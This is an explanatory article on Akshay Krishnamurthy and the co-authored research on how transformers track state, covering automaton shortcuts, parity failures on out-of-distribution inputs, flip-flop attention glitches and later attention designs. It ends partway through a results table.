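# Akshay Krishnamurthy on the limits and reliability of transformer reasoning

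## Krishnamurthy's work and the automaton model of reasoning

Akshay Krishnamurthy is a machine learning theorist and a senior principal research manager at Microsoft Research in New York City. Much of his published work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. Since 2022 he has also studied language models, particularly the transformer, the neural network design behind most of them. He co-authored two papers on how transformers carry out computations that seem to require many sequential steps. The first is *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* by Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022). The same five people wrote the second, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), about a task that requires remembering a single bit. The networks they trained efficiently compress long computations into a few layers, but make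 mistakes on unusual inputs.

### From reinforcement learning to language models

Krishnamurthy did his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Aarti Singh. According to Microsoft Research's profile of him, he then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft's New York lab and two years as an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst before returning to the lab. The profile gives his main interest as interactive learning, his term for any setting in which an algorithm uses feedback to decide what data to collect next. In a podcast interview that Microsoft Research (2020) published, he called reinforcement learning a very hard version of that problem because an agent's decisions determine what data it gets. For example, a news site that shows a reader ten stories gets no data on how the reader would have responded to others.

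Some of the work he described in that interview resembles the later work on transformers. He and his colleagues had been studying environments with a small number of hidden states, which an agent has to infer from rich observations such as camera images. Their 2019 algorithm, PCID, learned to do this one time step at a time, training each step partly on its estimate of the previous state. A wrong estimate could therefore make later estimates wrong, which Krishnamurthy said could cause catastrophic failure. Their next algorithm, Homer, trained a new decoder at every step and was much more robust.

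So he was already working on hidden states and on errors that build up over a sequence. Liu and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning researchers know the automata in the 2022 paper as deterministic Markov models, with the agent's actions as the inputs.

Krishnamurthy's work has moved on since the automata paper, which appeared at a conference in 2023. In 2024 he was first author of a paper on whether large language models can explore, in the reinforcement learning sense, when the whole problem is in their prompt. In 2025 he published papers on self-improvement and on preference optimization, which tunes a model to people's judgments of its answers. Eight of the nine papers he lists as new preprints or 2026 publications concern language models or reasoning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles.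 They found that reinforcement learning taught it to choose the better of the solution methods it already had and to carry them through on longer problems, but no new method appeared.

### What his "view" rests on

Readers have to infer Krishnamurthy's view of transformer reasoning mainly from papers he co-wrote. Bingbin Liu, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, is first author of both central papers and did most of the work on the automata paper as an intern at Microsoft. Krishnamurthy is listed fourth of five, but the four names after Liu's are in alphabetical order (Ash, Goel, Krishnamurthy, Zhang), so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. He seems to think well of the automata paper, since his homepage includes it among eight selected papers from his whole career. The flip-flop paper is not on that list.

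His own public remarks add little. When the 2020 interviewer asked what could go wrong once reinforcement learning reached the real world, Krishnamurthy named bias, safety and fairness, then added, "I don't claim to be an expert on those things at all." He said he would take advice from colleagues who were experts if his algorithms ever came near deployment. The interview took place about two years before his work on language models.

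A later talk is closer to the subject. Its abstract, in AISTATS's *Understanding Inference Time Compute*, concerns the extra computation a language model can use on a question after training, and the possibility that a model could check and refine its own answers. The Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute* announcement lists Krishnamurthy as the speaker. The abstract describes self-checking as a way to improve performance and contains no position on danger. The episode notes for *We condense 20 years of AI learning into 90 minutes*, a 90-minute podcast interview by Ramani and Chari, describe him as a researcher in reinforcement learning and interactive decision-making. The available record provides no basis for attributing a position on AI safety to him.

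In the 2020 interview, Krishnamurthy stressed that "provably efficient" described what he and his colleagues could prove about their own algorithm, and did not mean that other people's algorithms lacked the property. The automata paper calls for similar care, because its theorems concern what some transformer could compute with the right internal settings. They don't establish whether training finds those settings, so Liu and colleagues tested that by experiment.

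### Tracking a state

It is hard to prove anything about reasoning in general, so Liu and colleagues worked with a very simple relative of it. A semiautomaton, or automaton for short, is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. Write q_t for the state after t inputs, σ_t for the t-th input and δ for the rule. Then

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

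and a starting state q_0 completes the description. The machine keeps no record of the past except its current state. (In the stricter usage an automaton also has a table that turns states into outputs.)

The smallest interesting example is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. The machine has two states, odd and even. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The machine starts at even because it has read no ones. On the input 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, it runs as follows.

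| Position t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input σ_t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| State q_t | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even | odd |

The count in the third row is there for the reader. The automaton stores only one bit, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. Every input affects the parity, so changing the first input from 1 to 0 would reverse all eight states in the bottom row. A network that ignores even one symbol, however early, will do no better than guessing if that symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

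Liu and colleagues asked their networks to simulate the automaton, which means producing the whole bottom row from the input sequence. By their definition, a network simulates the automaton at a given length only if it gets every state right on every possible input of that length. For eight binary symbols that means 256 inputs, few enough to test one by one. Their experiments used sequences of 100 symbols, and there are more than 10^30 binary sequences of that length, too many to test. A proof can apply to all of them, but an accuracy of 99 percent or more was measured only on the kind of sequence the experimenters sampled.

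Much ordinary computation has this form, including long addition. To add 478 and 356, we start on the right with 8 and 6, which make 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7, 5 and the carried 1 make 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. Finally, 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, giving 834. The carry is a state with two values, the pair of digits in each column is the input, and the written digit is the output. The rule sets the new carry to 1 whenever the column's total reaches 10. In 999 + 1, a carry from the last column travels to the front and changes the leading digit, so this state can also link distant parts of the problem.

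Checking whether the brackets in computer code match requires a larger state, because the checker has to remember which brackets are still open and in what order. If the code uses round and square brackets nested at most three deep, there are 15 situations: one with nothing open, two with one bracket open, four with two and eight with three. Each new bracket moves the checker from one situation to another or shows that the code is malformed. Liu and colleagues list adders and depth-limited bracket languages as special cases of their problem, so what they prove about all automata applies to both. They also give the example of a Rubik's Cube, where the states are the arrangements of the cube and the inputs are turns of its faces.

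Following a story is a looser comparison. Suppose Anna has a key and gives it to Ben, who leaves it with Carla. To know who can open the door at the end, a reader has to track who holds the key, updating this only when a sentence changes it. That is state tracking, but the reader also has to understand from the wording that "leaves it with" moves the key. An automaton doesn't have to interpret wording, because every input symbol has one fixed effect.

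The automaton also follows a rule that never changes, whereas someone solving a hard problem must choose what to do next and sometimes go back. Its memory is finite, and automata could represent every algorithm only if they had unlimited states. A network could therefore track states perfectly and still reason badly. Failure to track states is stronger evidence about reasoning than success is, because a network that loses the carry will get the sum wrong however well it can explain addition.

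### Networks that take turns and networks that do not

A recurrent network is the obvious machine for this job. It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, by a formula with the same shape as the automaton's:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t)

Here u_t is the t-th input written as a list of numbers, h_t is the memory after reading it, and g is a small trained network. If g can represent the rule δ, the recurrent network can simulate the automaton by applying g repeatedly. Liu and colleagues used a type of recurrent network called the LSTM in their experiments. Recurrent networks are slow because each step can start only after the previous one finishes, so a sequence of T items takes T consecutive steps no matter how many processors are available.

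A transformer processes all positions of the text in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the operation by which one position draws a weighted mix of information from other positions. In the models Liu and colleagues trained, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. If v_s is the information held at position s, then position t receives

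α_{t,1} v_1 + α_{t,2} v_2 + … + α_{t,t} v_t

where the weights α are never negative and add up to 1. The network computes them afresh for each input. It can put nearly all the weight on one position, which amounts to looking up a single item, or spread it over many. With equal weights on all eight symbols of the parity example, the last position would receive their average, 5/8. The second part of the layer is a small network that works on each position separately and mixes nothing between them.

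A transformer's layers run in order, each on the output of the one before. Depth is the number of computation steps that must happen one after another. In a recurrent network it grows in proportion to T, the length of the input, but in a transformer it is proportional to the number of layers, which doesn't change with T. The transformers in the automata experiments had between 1 and 16 layers for sequences of 100 symbols. Practical models have a similar imbalance, since their inputs can run to thousands of tokens, or word-sized pieces of text.

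A transformer could copy the recurrent method by giving each transition its own layer, so that layer 1 computes q_1, layer 2 computes q_2, and so on. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own settings, so 100 symbols would need 100 separate layers, and a longer input would need more. A 16-layer transformer must compute the states for such an input another way, and Liu and colleagues proved that far shallower solutions exist for every automaton. Their result concerns a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out intermediate steps (chain of thought) makes a new pass for each token and reads its earlier steps back in, so it can do more work in sequence than its layers alone allow.

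### Inputs unlike the training data

A network trained on examples may learn the rule that produced them, or something else that agrees with the rule on nearly all the training examples. Ordinary test questions will not show which it learned, but out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind rare or absent in training, can. In the 2020 interview, Krishnamurthy borrowed a colleague's illustration of generalization, that someone who learned to ride a bike in Brooklyn should also be able to ride in Amsterdam.

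For the parity task, Liu and colleagues drew training sequences with each symbol equally likely to be 0 or 1. A sequence of 100 such symbols has about 50 ones, and the total falls between 40 and 60 more than 95 percent of the time. A sequence with 90 ones is still a valid input, and the automaton handles it like any other, flipping its bit 90 times. But a million random training sequences would almost certainly not include one. A sequence of 200 symbols differs from the training data in another way, since it contains positions that never appeared in training.

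When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, their LSTM stayed perfectly accurate. The transformers, which had scored above 99 percent on sequences like those in their training data, became less accurate as the proportion moved further from one half.

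## How transformers shorten long computations, and where the shortcuts fail

The transformers had at most 16 layers but could process 100 symbols by using what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, which helps explain why they failed where the LSTM did not. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that simulates an automaton over T steps with depth o(T), which means that depth divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

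This definition allows some useless solutions. A network could store the right answer for every possible input, but it would have to be impossibly wide. It could also use 10 layers that each handle a block of 10 symbols, but the width needed generally grows exponentially with block size. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T.

### Two shortcuts for parity

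The earlier input, 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, ends in the state odd. The step-by-step method needs eight steps in a row to find this. A quicker method treats each symbol as an instruction, with 1 meaning "flip the state" and 0 meaning "keep it". Any two instructions in a row can be replaced by one. For example, flip then keep is a flip, and flip then flip is a keep. A network can therefore combine neighboring instructions in pairs, all at the same time, without knowing the state.

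| Stage | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Start | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, keep, flip |
| After round 1 | flip, keep, flip, flip |
| After round 2 | flip, keep |
| After round 3 | flip |

The whole input amounts to one flip, which changes the state from even to odd. Eight symbols need three rounds, 100 need seven and a million need 20, because doubling the length adds only one round. The table shows only the final state, but a transformer can find all eight states in the same three rounds. Each position combines its instruction with the one held 1 place back, then 2 places back, then 4. After round k, each position holds the net effect of the last 2^k symbols, or of all the symbols so far if there are fewer.

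Counting is even quicker. Attention with equal weights gives the last position the average of the symbols, 5/8, and multiplying by the position number, 8, gives a total of 5. This total is odd, so the state is odd. A single layer is enough at any length, since attention can add up any number of items at once. But the small network inside that layer has to turn the total into "odd" or "even". In Liu and colleagues' construction, it stores the answer for every possible total, so its width grows with T.

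### What the theorems guarantee

Combining instructions in pairs works for every automaton. With more than two states, each instruction becomes a table that lists where each state goes, and two tables combine into one. Liu and colleagues use this in their first theorem to construct a transformer of depth O(log T), meaning at most a constant times log T. If the automaton has |Q| states, the attention part needs a width of O(|Q|) and the position-by-position part needs O(|Q|²).

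Their second theorem generalizes counting to what they call solvable automata, with a depth of O(|Q|² log |Q|) that doesn't depend on T. The proof uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks automata into simple parts, much as whole numbers factor into primes. A solvable automaton breaks into counters that wrap around, like parity, and flip-flops, which store one bit until a new one overwrites it. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, and each part's output feeds the next.

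For example, suppose a piece moves around a circular track of 10 places, and the inputs are "advance" and "reverse direction". The number of reversals so far, modulo 2, gives the current direction. The network can then count each advance as +1 or −1 depending on the direction, and take the sum modulo 10 to find the place. This computation uses two wrap-around counters, one after the other, regardless of the sequence's length.

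The drawback is width, because the second theorem's bound contains a term proportional to T and another that grows doubly exponentially with the number of states. For a large automaton, the theorem therefore shows that a solution exists but doesn't give a practical design. It also gives no method for finding the decomposition.

The third theorem shows that a much smaller network is enough for one kind of automaton, a walker on a line of n cells who moves left or right and stays put when a wall blocks the way. To work out the walker's position, the network finds the last time the walker stood in an end cell and adds up only the moves after that. No wall has blocked any of those moves, whereas a sum of all the moves would wrongly include blocked ones. Liu and colleagues do this with depth 2 for any T and n. Their construction needs max-pooling, an operation that takes the largest of several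 numbers. Without it, the network needs either a width exponential in n or a depth of O(log n).

In their fourth theorem, Liu and colleagues proved that, for any non-solvable automaton, no transformer with polynomial width and O(log T) bits of numerical precision can keep its depth constant as T grows, unless TC0 = NC1. Consider an automaton that tracks a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone repeatedly rearranges them. It has five states, and it is non-solvable if the inputs include enough different rearrangements. With four cups, it is always solvable. Liu and colleagues give 60 states as the smallest non-solvable case, but 60 is the number of even rearrangements of five objects, and those rearrangements can act on as few as five states.

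TC0 and NC1 are classes of problems that small parallel circuits can solve. TC0 circuits have constant depth and may use gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC1 circuits have depth O(log T), and each gate takes only a few inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most experts expect that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0, but nobody had proved this when Liu and colleagues wrote.

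Nobody seems to have proved it since, even though AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reviewed the latest batch in late November, and it did not include TC0 versus NC1. The most prominent result was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that its proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. The fourth theorem therefore still depends on an unproved assumption.

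### What training finds

Liu and colleagues tested whether training produces such solutions by training transformers similar to GPT-2 on 19 automata. Each network received at most a million random sequences, far too few for it to succeed by memorizing them.

For each of the 19 automata, at least one network scored above 99 percent on new sequences of the same kind. This includes the two non-solvable automata, which involve rearrangements of five objects. More complex automata needed more layers, as the theory suggests.

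However, these scores come from the best of 20 training runs. Training was very unstable. Accuracy varied widely between runs, sometimes fell during training, and in some cases decayed after the network had learned the task. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can find accurate shallow solutions, but it gives little reason to expect that any particular run will find one.

High accuracy also doesn't show which solution a network has learned. Liu and colleagues looked inside a few of their networks and, for the walker task, found attention patterns that matched their construction, including some that picked out the last visit to a wall. They did not claim that the networks had learned their constructions in general.

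Li, Guo and Andreas, an independent group, later studied this much more closely in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They trained language models to follow rearrangements of three or five objects, using a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each. Most experiments started from Pythia models, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They then ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values affected the answer.

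If a model works step by step, the influence of the first rearrangement should move along the sequence one position per layer. If it combines rearrangements in pairs, the distance this influence travels should grow exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found the exponential pattern. They also trained simple classifiers to read the state off each layer, and the length of sequence on which these succeeded grew exponentially with depth too.

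Some models used a variant in which they first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, which takes only a count, and then found the rest by combining in groups. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that combined in groups from the start usually did better on longer sequences.

The study therefore supports the first theorem's circuit but not the second's. Three objects are few enough for a constant-depth solution, but no model showed signs of using one for the whole task. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient signs of each method. They also leave open whether models track state this way when reading ordinary language.

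### Why the shortcuts break

The parity networks' failures suggest that they count the ones and then classify the total as odd or even. Among 100 fair random bits, 75 or more ones occur only about 3 times in 10 million. A network that counts will therefore have had almost no training on whether 78 is odd or even, and training on totals near 50 doesn't help much unless it has learned that odd and even keep alternating. When 90 percent of the bits are ones, nearly every sequence has more than 75 ones.

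Liu and colleagues checked this explanation by plotting accuracy against the number of ones, and found that accuracy fell at totals that were rare in training. A network that combined instructions in pairs shouldn't have this problem, because every combination of flip and keep would have appeared many times in training. The LSTM doesn't need a total either.

The same explanation predicts a few errors on ordinary test data. If a test sequence happens to have an unusual total, a network that was never trained on that total may get it wrong.

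On parity and bracket matching, the transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those used in training, while the LSTM's stayed perfect. Part of the problem is that the position numbers are unfamiliar. When Liu and colleagues shifted the numbers at random during training, so that the network saw all of them, accuracy improved but did not reach 100 percent. Li and colleagues' models behaved similarly, with perfect accuracy up to about the training length and then a steep drop.

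The transformers were also less reliable when the training data gave less information. In the main experiment, the training data included the correct state after every symbol. Liu and colleagues hid some of these states at random for the task with rearrangements of five objects. When few states remained visible, the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, but the LSTM was unaffected. Showing only part of the state at every step, such as whether the walker was at a wall, did much less harm. On five tasks of that kind, the transformers scored at least 99.6 percent and the LSTM scored 100.

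### Two meanings of "shortcut"

A shortcut in Liu and colleagues' sense is a kind of computation that gives the right state on every input. For example, counting the ones in a sequence and taking the remainder after dividing by two always gives the correct parity. Machine learning researchers usually use "shortcut" as a criticism, to mean a spurious pattern that happens to work on the training data, as when an image classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them.

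The two meanings meet when a network learns the algorithm incompletely. In the authors' words, "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". The counting network has introduced a quantity that the automaton doesn't have, the total, and has to learn what to do with each of its values. It can learn this only for the values that the training data covers. A network that handles totals from 30 to 70 will look perfect on typical inputs, and what it has really learned is a rule that holds for typical inputs. (Liu and colleagues write that such a network can "hallucinate" extra variables, which has nothing to do with a chatbot inventing facts.)

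A shortcut needs far fewer consecutive steps than a recurrent network, so it is much faster to train and use. But it may be less robust, because it may depend on quantities that the training data doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither design is better overall, even for problems as simple as these.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the transformer work step by step. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write each state into a scratchpad and read it back before computing the next, an early form of chain of thought. They also added a recency bias, which makes attention favor nearby positions. Together, these changes encouraged the model to use the state it had just written instead of adding up the whole sequence. It stayed perfectly accurate both when the proportion of ones changed and when the sequences were longer than in training. But it now needed one pass per symbol,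 so it lost the shortcut's speed advantage.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), which Krishnamurthy co-wrote, presents a later method that is meant to keep the speed. It starts from the same diagnosis, that a transformer can look up any earlier token, so nothing forces it to compress the past into a compact state with a consistent rule for updating it. The paper cites the automata paper among its evidence that transformers learn shortcuts that generalize badly.

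Their method adds a second task to training. Let h_t be the transformer's internal state at position t, taken from its final layer, and let x_{t+1} be the next token. A small extra network p has to predict the next internal state from these two alone:

ĥ_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1})

This has the same form as the automaton's rule. The full training objective is

L = L_token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_output

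L_token is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. L_state measures how far ĥ is from the true h, and L_output measures how much the token predictions made from ĥ differ from those made from h. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. The method can also apply p repeatedly to predict several states ahead. The transformer still processes every position in parallel, and it can run without p after training.

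Teoh and colleagues proved that if training met both goals perfectly, each h_t would be a belief state, a summary of everything in the past that helps predict the future. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this. Training for both goals doesn't change the transformer's depth, though, so the limit on non-solvable automata still applies. Unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width could hold a belief state for the five cups on arbitrarily long sequences.

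To test world modeling, they trained models on 91 million random routes through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. A good model should give the same continuation for two routes that reach the same corner and share a destination. To test reasoning, they used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by computing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The table compares the new method with ordinary next-token training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead.

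| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan: valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Manhattan: valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Manhattan: same continuation from the same corner | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Manhattan: effective dimensions of the internal state | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Countdown: solved, predicting 1 step ahead | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
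| Countdown: solved, predicting 8 steps ahead | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

(Next-token training has no such setting, so its Countdown score appears twice.)

All the models chose a legal next turn 100 percent of the time on routes like those in training, so the usual measure of accuracy would not have shown the differences in the table. Next-latent prediction clearly beats next-token training. Its lead over multi-token prediction is smaller and disappears on the detour test. In Countdown, that lead is large when both methods predict one step ahead and almost gone when they predict eight, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model look ahead, whichever method is used.

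The method also solved nearly every case of a path-finding puzzle on three kinds of graph, while each rival method failed on at least one kind. None of these tests repeats the parity experiment with a changed proportion of ones, so they don't show whether the method fixes that failure.

The gains were slight on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The best next-latent model averaged 59.21 percent on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 58.82 percent for next-token training, but was slightly worse at predicting the next token of web text. It generated text up to 3.3 times as fast, because the small network can draft several tokens for the transformer to check in parallel.

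## Rare errors on a one-bit memory task

The parity networks failed on totals that were rare in their training data. A task with nothing to count should avoid that problem. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested transformers on such a task, the one-bit memory of a flip-flop. The transformers got every ordinary test question right but made scattered mistakes on unusual sequences. Liu and colleagues call these mistakes attention glitches, meaning sporadic failures of a trained attention-based network to retrieve the correct item.

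### Writing, ignoring and reading

A flip-flop is an automaton with two states, 0 and 1, and three inputs: write 0, write 1 and do nothing. Flip-flop language modeling (FFLM) represents this automaton as strings of text. Each string alternates between instructions and bits, and the instructions are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read). The bit after every r must match the bit after the most recent w. Each string starts with a write and ends with a read.

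In the string "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the first pair stores a 0. The next two pairs contain the bits 1 and 0, but the model should ignore both, so the read must return the stored 0. A model that copied the latest bit would also be right here, but it would be wrong on "w 0 i 0 i 1 r", where the answer is still 0. The bits after w and i are random, so no model can predict them, and Liu and colleagues therefore scored only the bits after r.

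The carry in long addition is a flip-flop too. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more sets the carry to 1, a sum of 8 or less sets it to 0, and a sum of 9 leaves it unchanged. Flip-flops are also one of the two kinds of parts in the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, and automata without wrap-around counters can be built from flip-flops alone. A network with unreliable flip-flops would therefore have trouble with many larger computations.

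The task ought to suit a transformer, because attention is a way of looking things up. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers with one attention head each are enough. The first layer marks each w and the bit after it. The second finds the latest marked position, using the score

c × (m_j + j/T)

for position j, where m_j is 1 if the position is marked and 0 otherwise. In the first example above, T is 8 and positions 1 and 2 are marked. Leaving out c, they score 1.125 and 1.25, while the r at position 7 scores only 0.875. Position 2 wins, and it holds the right bit, 0. If c is large enough, nearly all the attention goes there, and the small network after it rounds away the remainder. A transformer with two or more layers that fails at FFLM therefore has a solution available and hasn't learned it.

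### Errors on sparse and dense sequences

The training sequences had 512 symbols, or 256 pairs. Of the instructions, 80 percent were ignores, and the rest were split evenly between writes and reads. Two of the three test sets changed these proportions. The sparse set had 98 percent ignores, so the model often had to look far back for the right write. The dense set had only 10 percent, so the model had to pick the right write from many.

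| Test set | Ignore instructions | Average writes per sequence | Sequences | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 26 | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 3,000 | 345,781 |

Every sequence in the sparse and dense sets could have appeared in training, but most were extremely unlikely to. For example, the chance that the 100 instructions after a write include no other write is 0.9^100 in the training data, or about 1 in 38,000. In the sparse set it is 0.99^100, or 37 percent.

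The baseline transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times with different random seeds, using 160,000 sequences each time. Including variations in size, settings and training data, they trained 10,625 transformers in total.

Apart from a few runs that never converged, the finished models made no errors on the ordinary test set, but they did make errors on the sparse and dense sets. The error rate on those sets differed greatly from seed to seed, and it rose and fell within a single training run while the score on the ordinary set stayed flat. Changing only the initial settings, or only the sample of training data, could change the outcome. The errors did not cluster at one distance between the write and the read, so there was no clear length below which the model was reliable.

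A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on either set in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the transformers' training. Larger LSTMs also made no errors, although Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks might fail over much longer distances.

The transformers' long tail of errors appeared on test sets designed to contain rare sequences. A model's error rate on the sparse set is not an estimate of how often it would fail on ordinary sequences, where the measured rate was zero.

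### Why a perfect test score may not be enough

Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100 percent as a failure to learn the task. This standard is much stricter than usual, but the rule is simple and every read has one right answer. They also argue that small error rates grow when a flip-flop is one part of a larger computation.

If each read fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting all 26,508 reads right is (1 − p)^26,508, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.000113. A perfect score on the ordinary test set therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 1 in 9,000. The 500 runs add less evidence than they seem to, because they were all tested on the same 1,000 sequences. A kind of sequence that occurs once in 10,000 was probably not among them.

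Now suppose that a long computation needs 10,000 retrievals and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

so a component that is 99.99 percent accurate would spoil most such computations if every retrieval mattered. That may be too pessimistic. Errors that depend on the kind of sequence will tend to occur together, in which case fewer computations contain an error but some contain several. A wrong retrieval also does no harm if nothing later uses it.

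### How attention can miss

The models' errors can't all come from using only recent symbols. That would account for errors on sparse sequences, but not on dense ones, where the last write is usually close. The models also got most of the sparse reads right, which they couldn't have done using only recent symbols. Liu and colleagues propose two other mechanisms.

The first is diluted attention. Attention converts a score for each position into a weight, by an operation called softmax that takes the exponential of each score and divides by their sum. Suppose that every score lies between −s and s. Then no position can receive a weight larger than

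e^(2s) / (e^(2s) + T − 1)

because each of the other T − 1 positions keeps a small share. For s = 5, this limit is 0.98 at a length of 512 but only 0.18 at 100,000. To get back to 0.98 at the greater length, the network would need scores of more than 7.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, a paper from 2025, offers a way around the limit. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with an operation called α-entmax, which can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. If the gap in scores is large enough, the relevant positions then keep their weight however long the sequence gets.

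Dilution need not produce a wrong answer, because a network can represent ignored symbols so that they add nothing to the weighted sum. If a stored 1 counts as +1 and a stored 0 as −1, a weight of 0.18 on the correct write gives +0.18 or −0.18, and the next layer can recover the bit from the sign. But ten old writes of the opposite bit, with a weight of 0.02 each, would total 0.20 and reverse the sign. Dense sequences have more than four times as many writes as the training sequences, so Liu and colleagues consider dilution a possible cause of the errors there. It is a weaker explanation for the errors on sparse sequences, which contain few writes and were no longer than the training sequences.

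The second mechanism is sharp attention that goes to the wrong place. Liu and colleagues analyzed a single attention layer that receives each position's number as an input. The score that position i gives to position j then includes a term

a × i × j

where a depends on the trained weights. The other terms grow no faster than the length of the sequence, so this one dominates when the sequence is long enough.

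If a is positive and the only write is at the start, a distant read will eventually favor recent positions that hold nothing useful. If a is negative and a second write comes just before the end, the read will eventually favor the old write over the new one. The layer can work at every length only if a is exactly zero, but a value close to zero can pass unnoticed in training. With a = 0.00001, the term is 0.1 when i and j are both 100, but 10 when both are 1,000.

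Liu and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a one-layer model they trained on sequences of 500 symbols. On a sequence of 834 symbols with two writes, attention first went to the correct write, then drifted, and by the end nearly all of it was on recent symbols that carried no information.

Neither mechanism has been shown to cause the errors in the main experiments. The second proof covers a one-layer model with one way of encoding position and sequences of unlimited length, whereas the baseline had six layers and a fixed sequence length of 512. The attention patterns of larger models are also hard to interpret, since some models put more weight on a wrong symbol than on the right one and still gave the correct answer.

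### What reduces the errors

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the errors by changing the training data, the size of the model and the training method.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rare sequences included in training | Far fewer errors on both sets, and none detected in 6 of 25 runs |
| More ordinary data or more training steps | Fewer sparse errors but more dense errors |
| Different network size | No consistent effect |
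| Dropout of 0.5 on the input representations | About 100 times fewer sparse errors |
| Attention sharpening | About 10 times fewer errors |
| Fixed instead of trainable position encodings | Fewer dense errors, no clear benefit on sparse ones |

Training on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense sequences worked best by a wide margin. It broadens the training data so that the sparse and dense tests no longer contain anything unusual for the model. Even so, 19 of the 25 runs made at least one error. Liu and colleagues conclude that recurrence and broader training data both "work perfectly", which describes the LSTM's results better than the results of mixed training. For the six runs without errors, zero errors in 353,875 sparse reads is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 in 118,000, by the same calculation as before.

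Dropout randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, which discourages it from relying on any one of them. Attention sharpening adds a penalty for spreading attention over many positions. It produced sharper attention and, in one case, a head that matched the ideal lookup, but some models attended sharply to the first write in a sequence when they should have used a later one. The best models came from tuning several of these methods together, and they still made errors.

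Chain of thought had helped with parity, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on this task. They suspect that glitches could still occur with it, because the network may need several flip-flop operations to produce a single written step.

### Later designs

Since 2023, several groups have used FFLM to test new forms of attention. *PaTH Attention* (2025) changes how a transformer represents position. Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), in which the effect of position depends only on how far apart two symbols are. In PaTH it also depends on the symbols between them. The score between positions i and j is

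k_jᵀ H_{j+1} … H_i q_i, with H_t = I − β_t w_t w_tᵀ

where q_i describes what position i is looking for and k_j what position j offers. The network computes w_t, a vector of length 1, and the number β_t from the symbol at position t and its neighbors. When β_t is 1, H_t deletes the part of the match that lies along w_t. A new write can therefore delete the feature by which a later read would have found the older writes.

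The table gives error rates for models with one layer, two attention heads and 64 dimensions. The Forgetting Transformer uses learned gates to lower the scores of older positions, and stick-breaking attention also favors recent ones.

| Model | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
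| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

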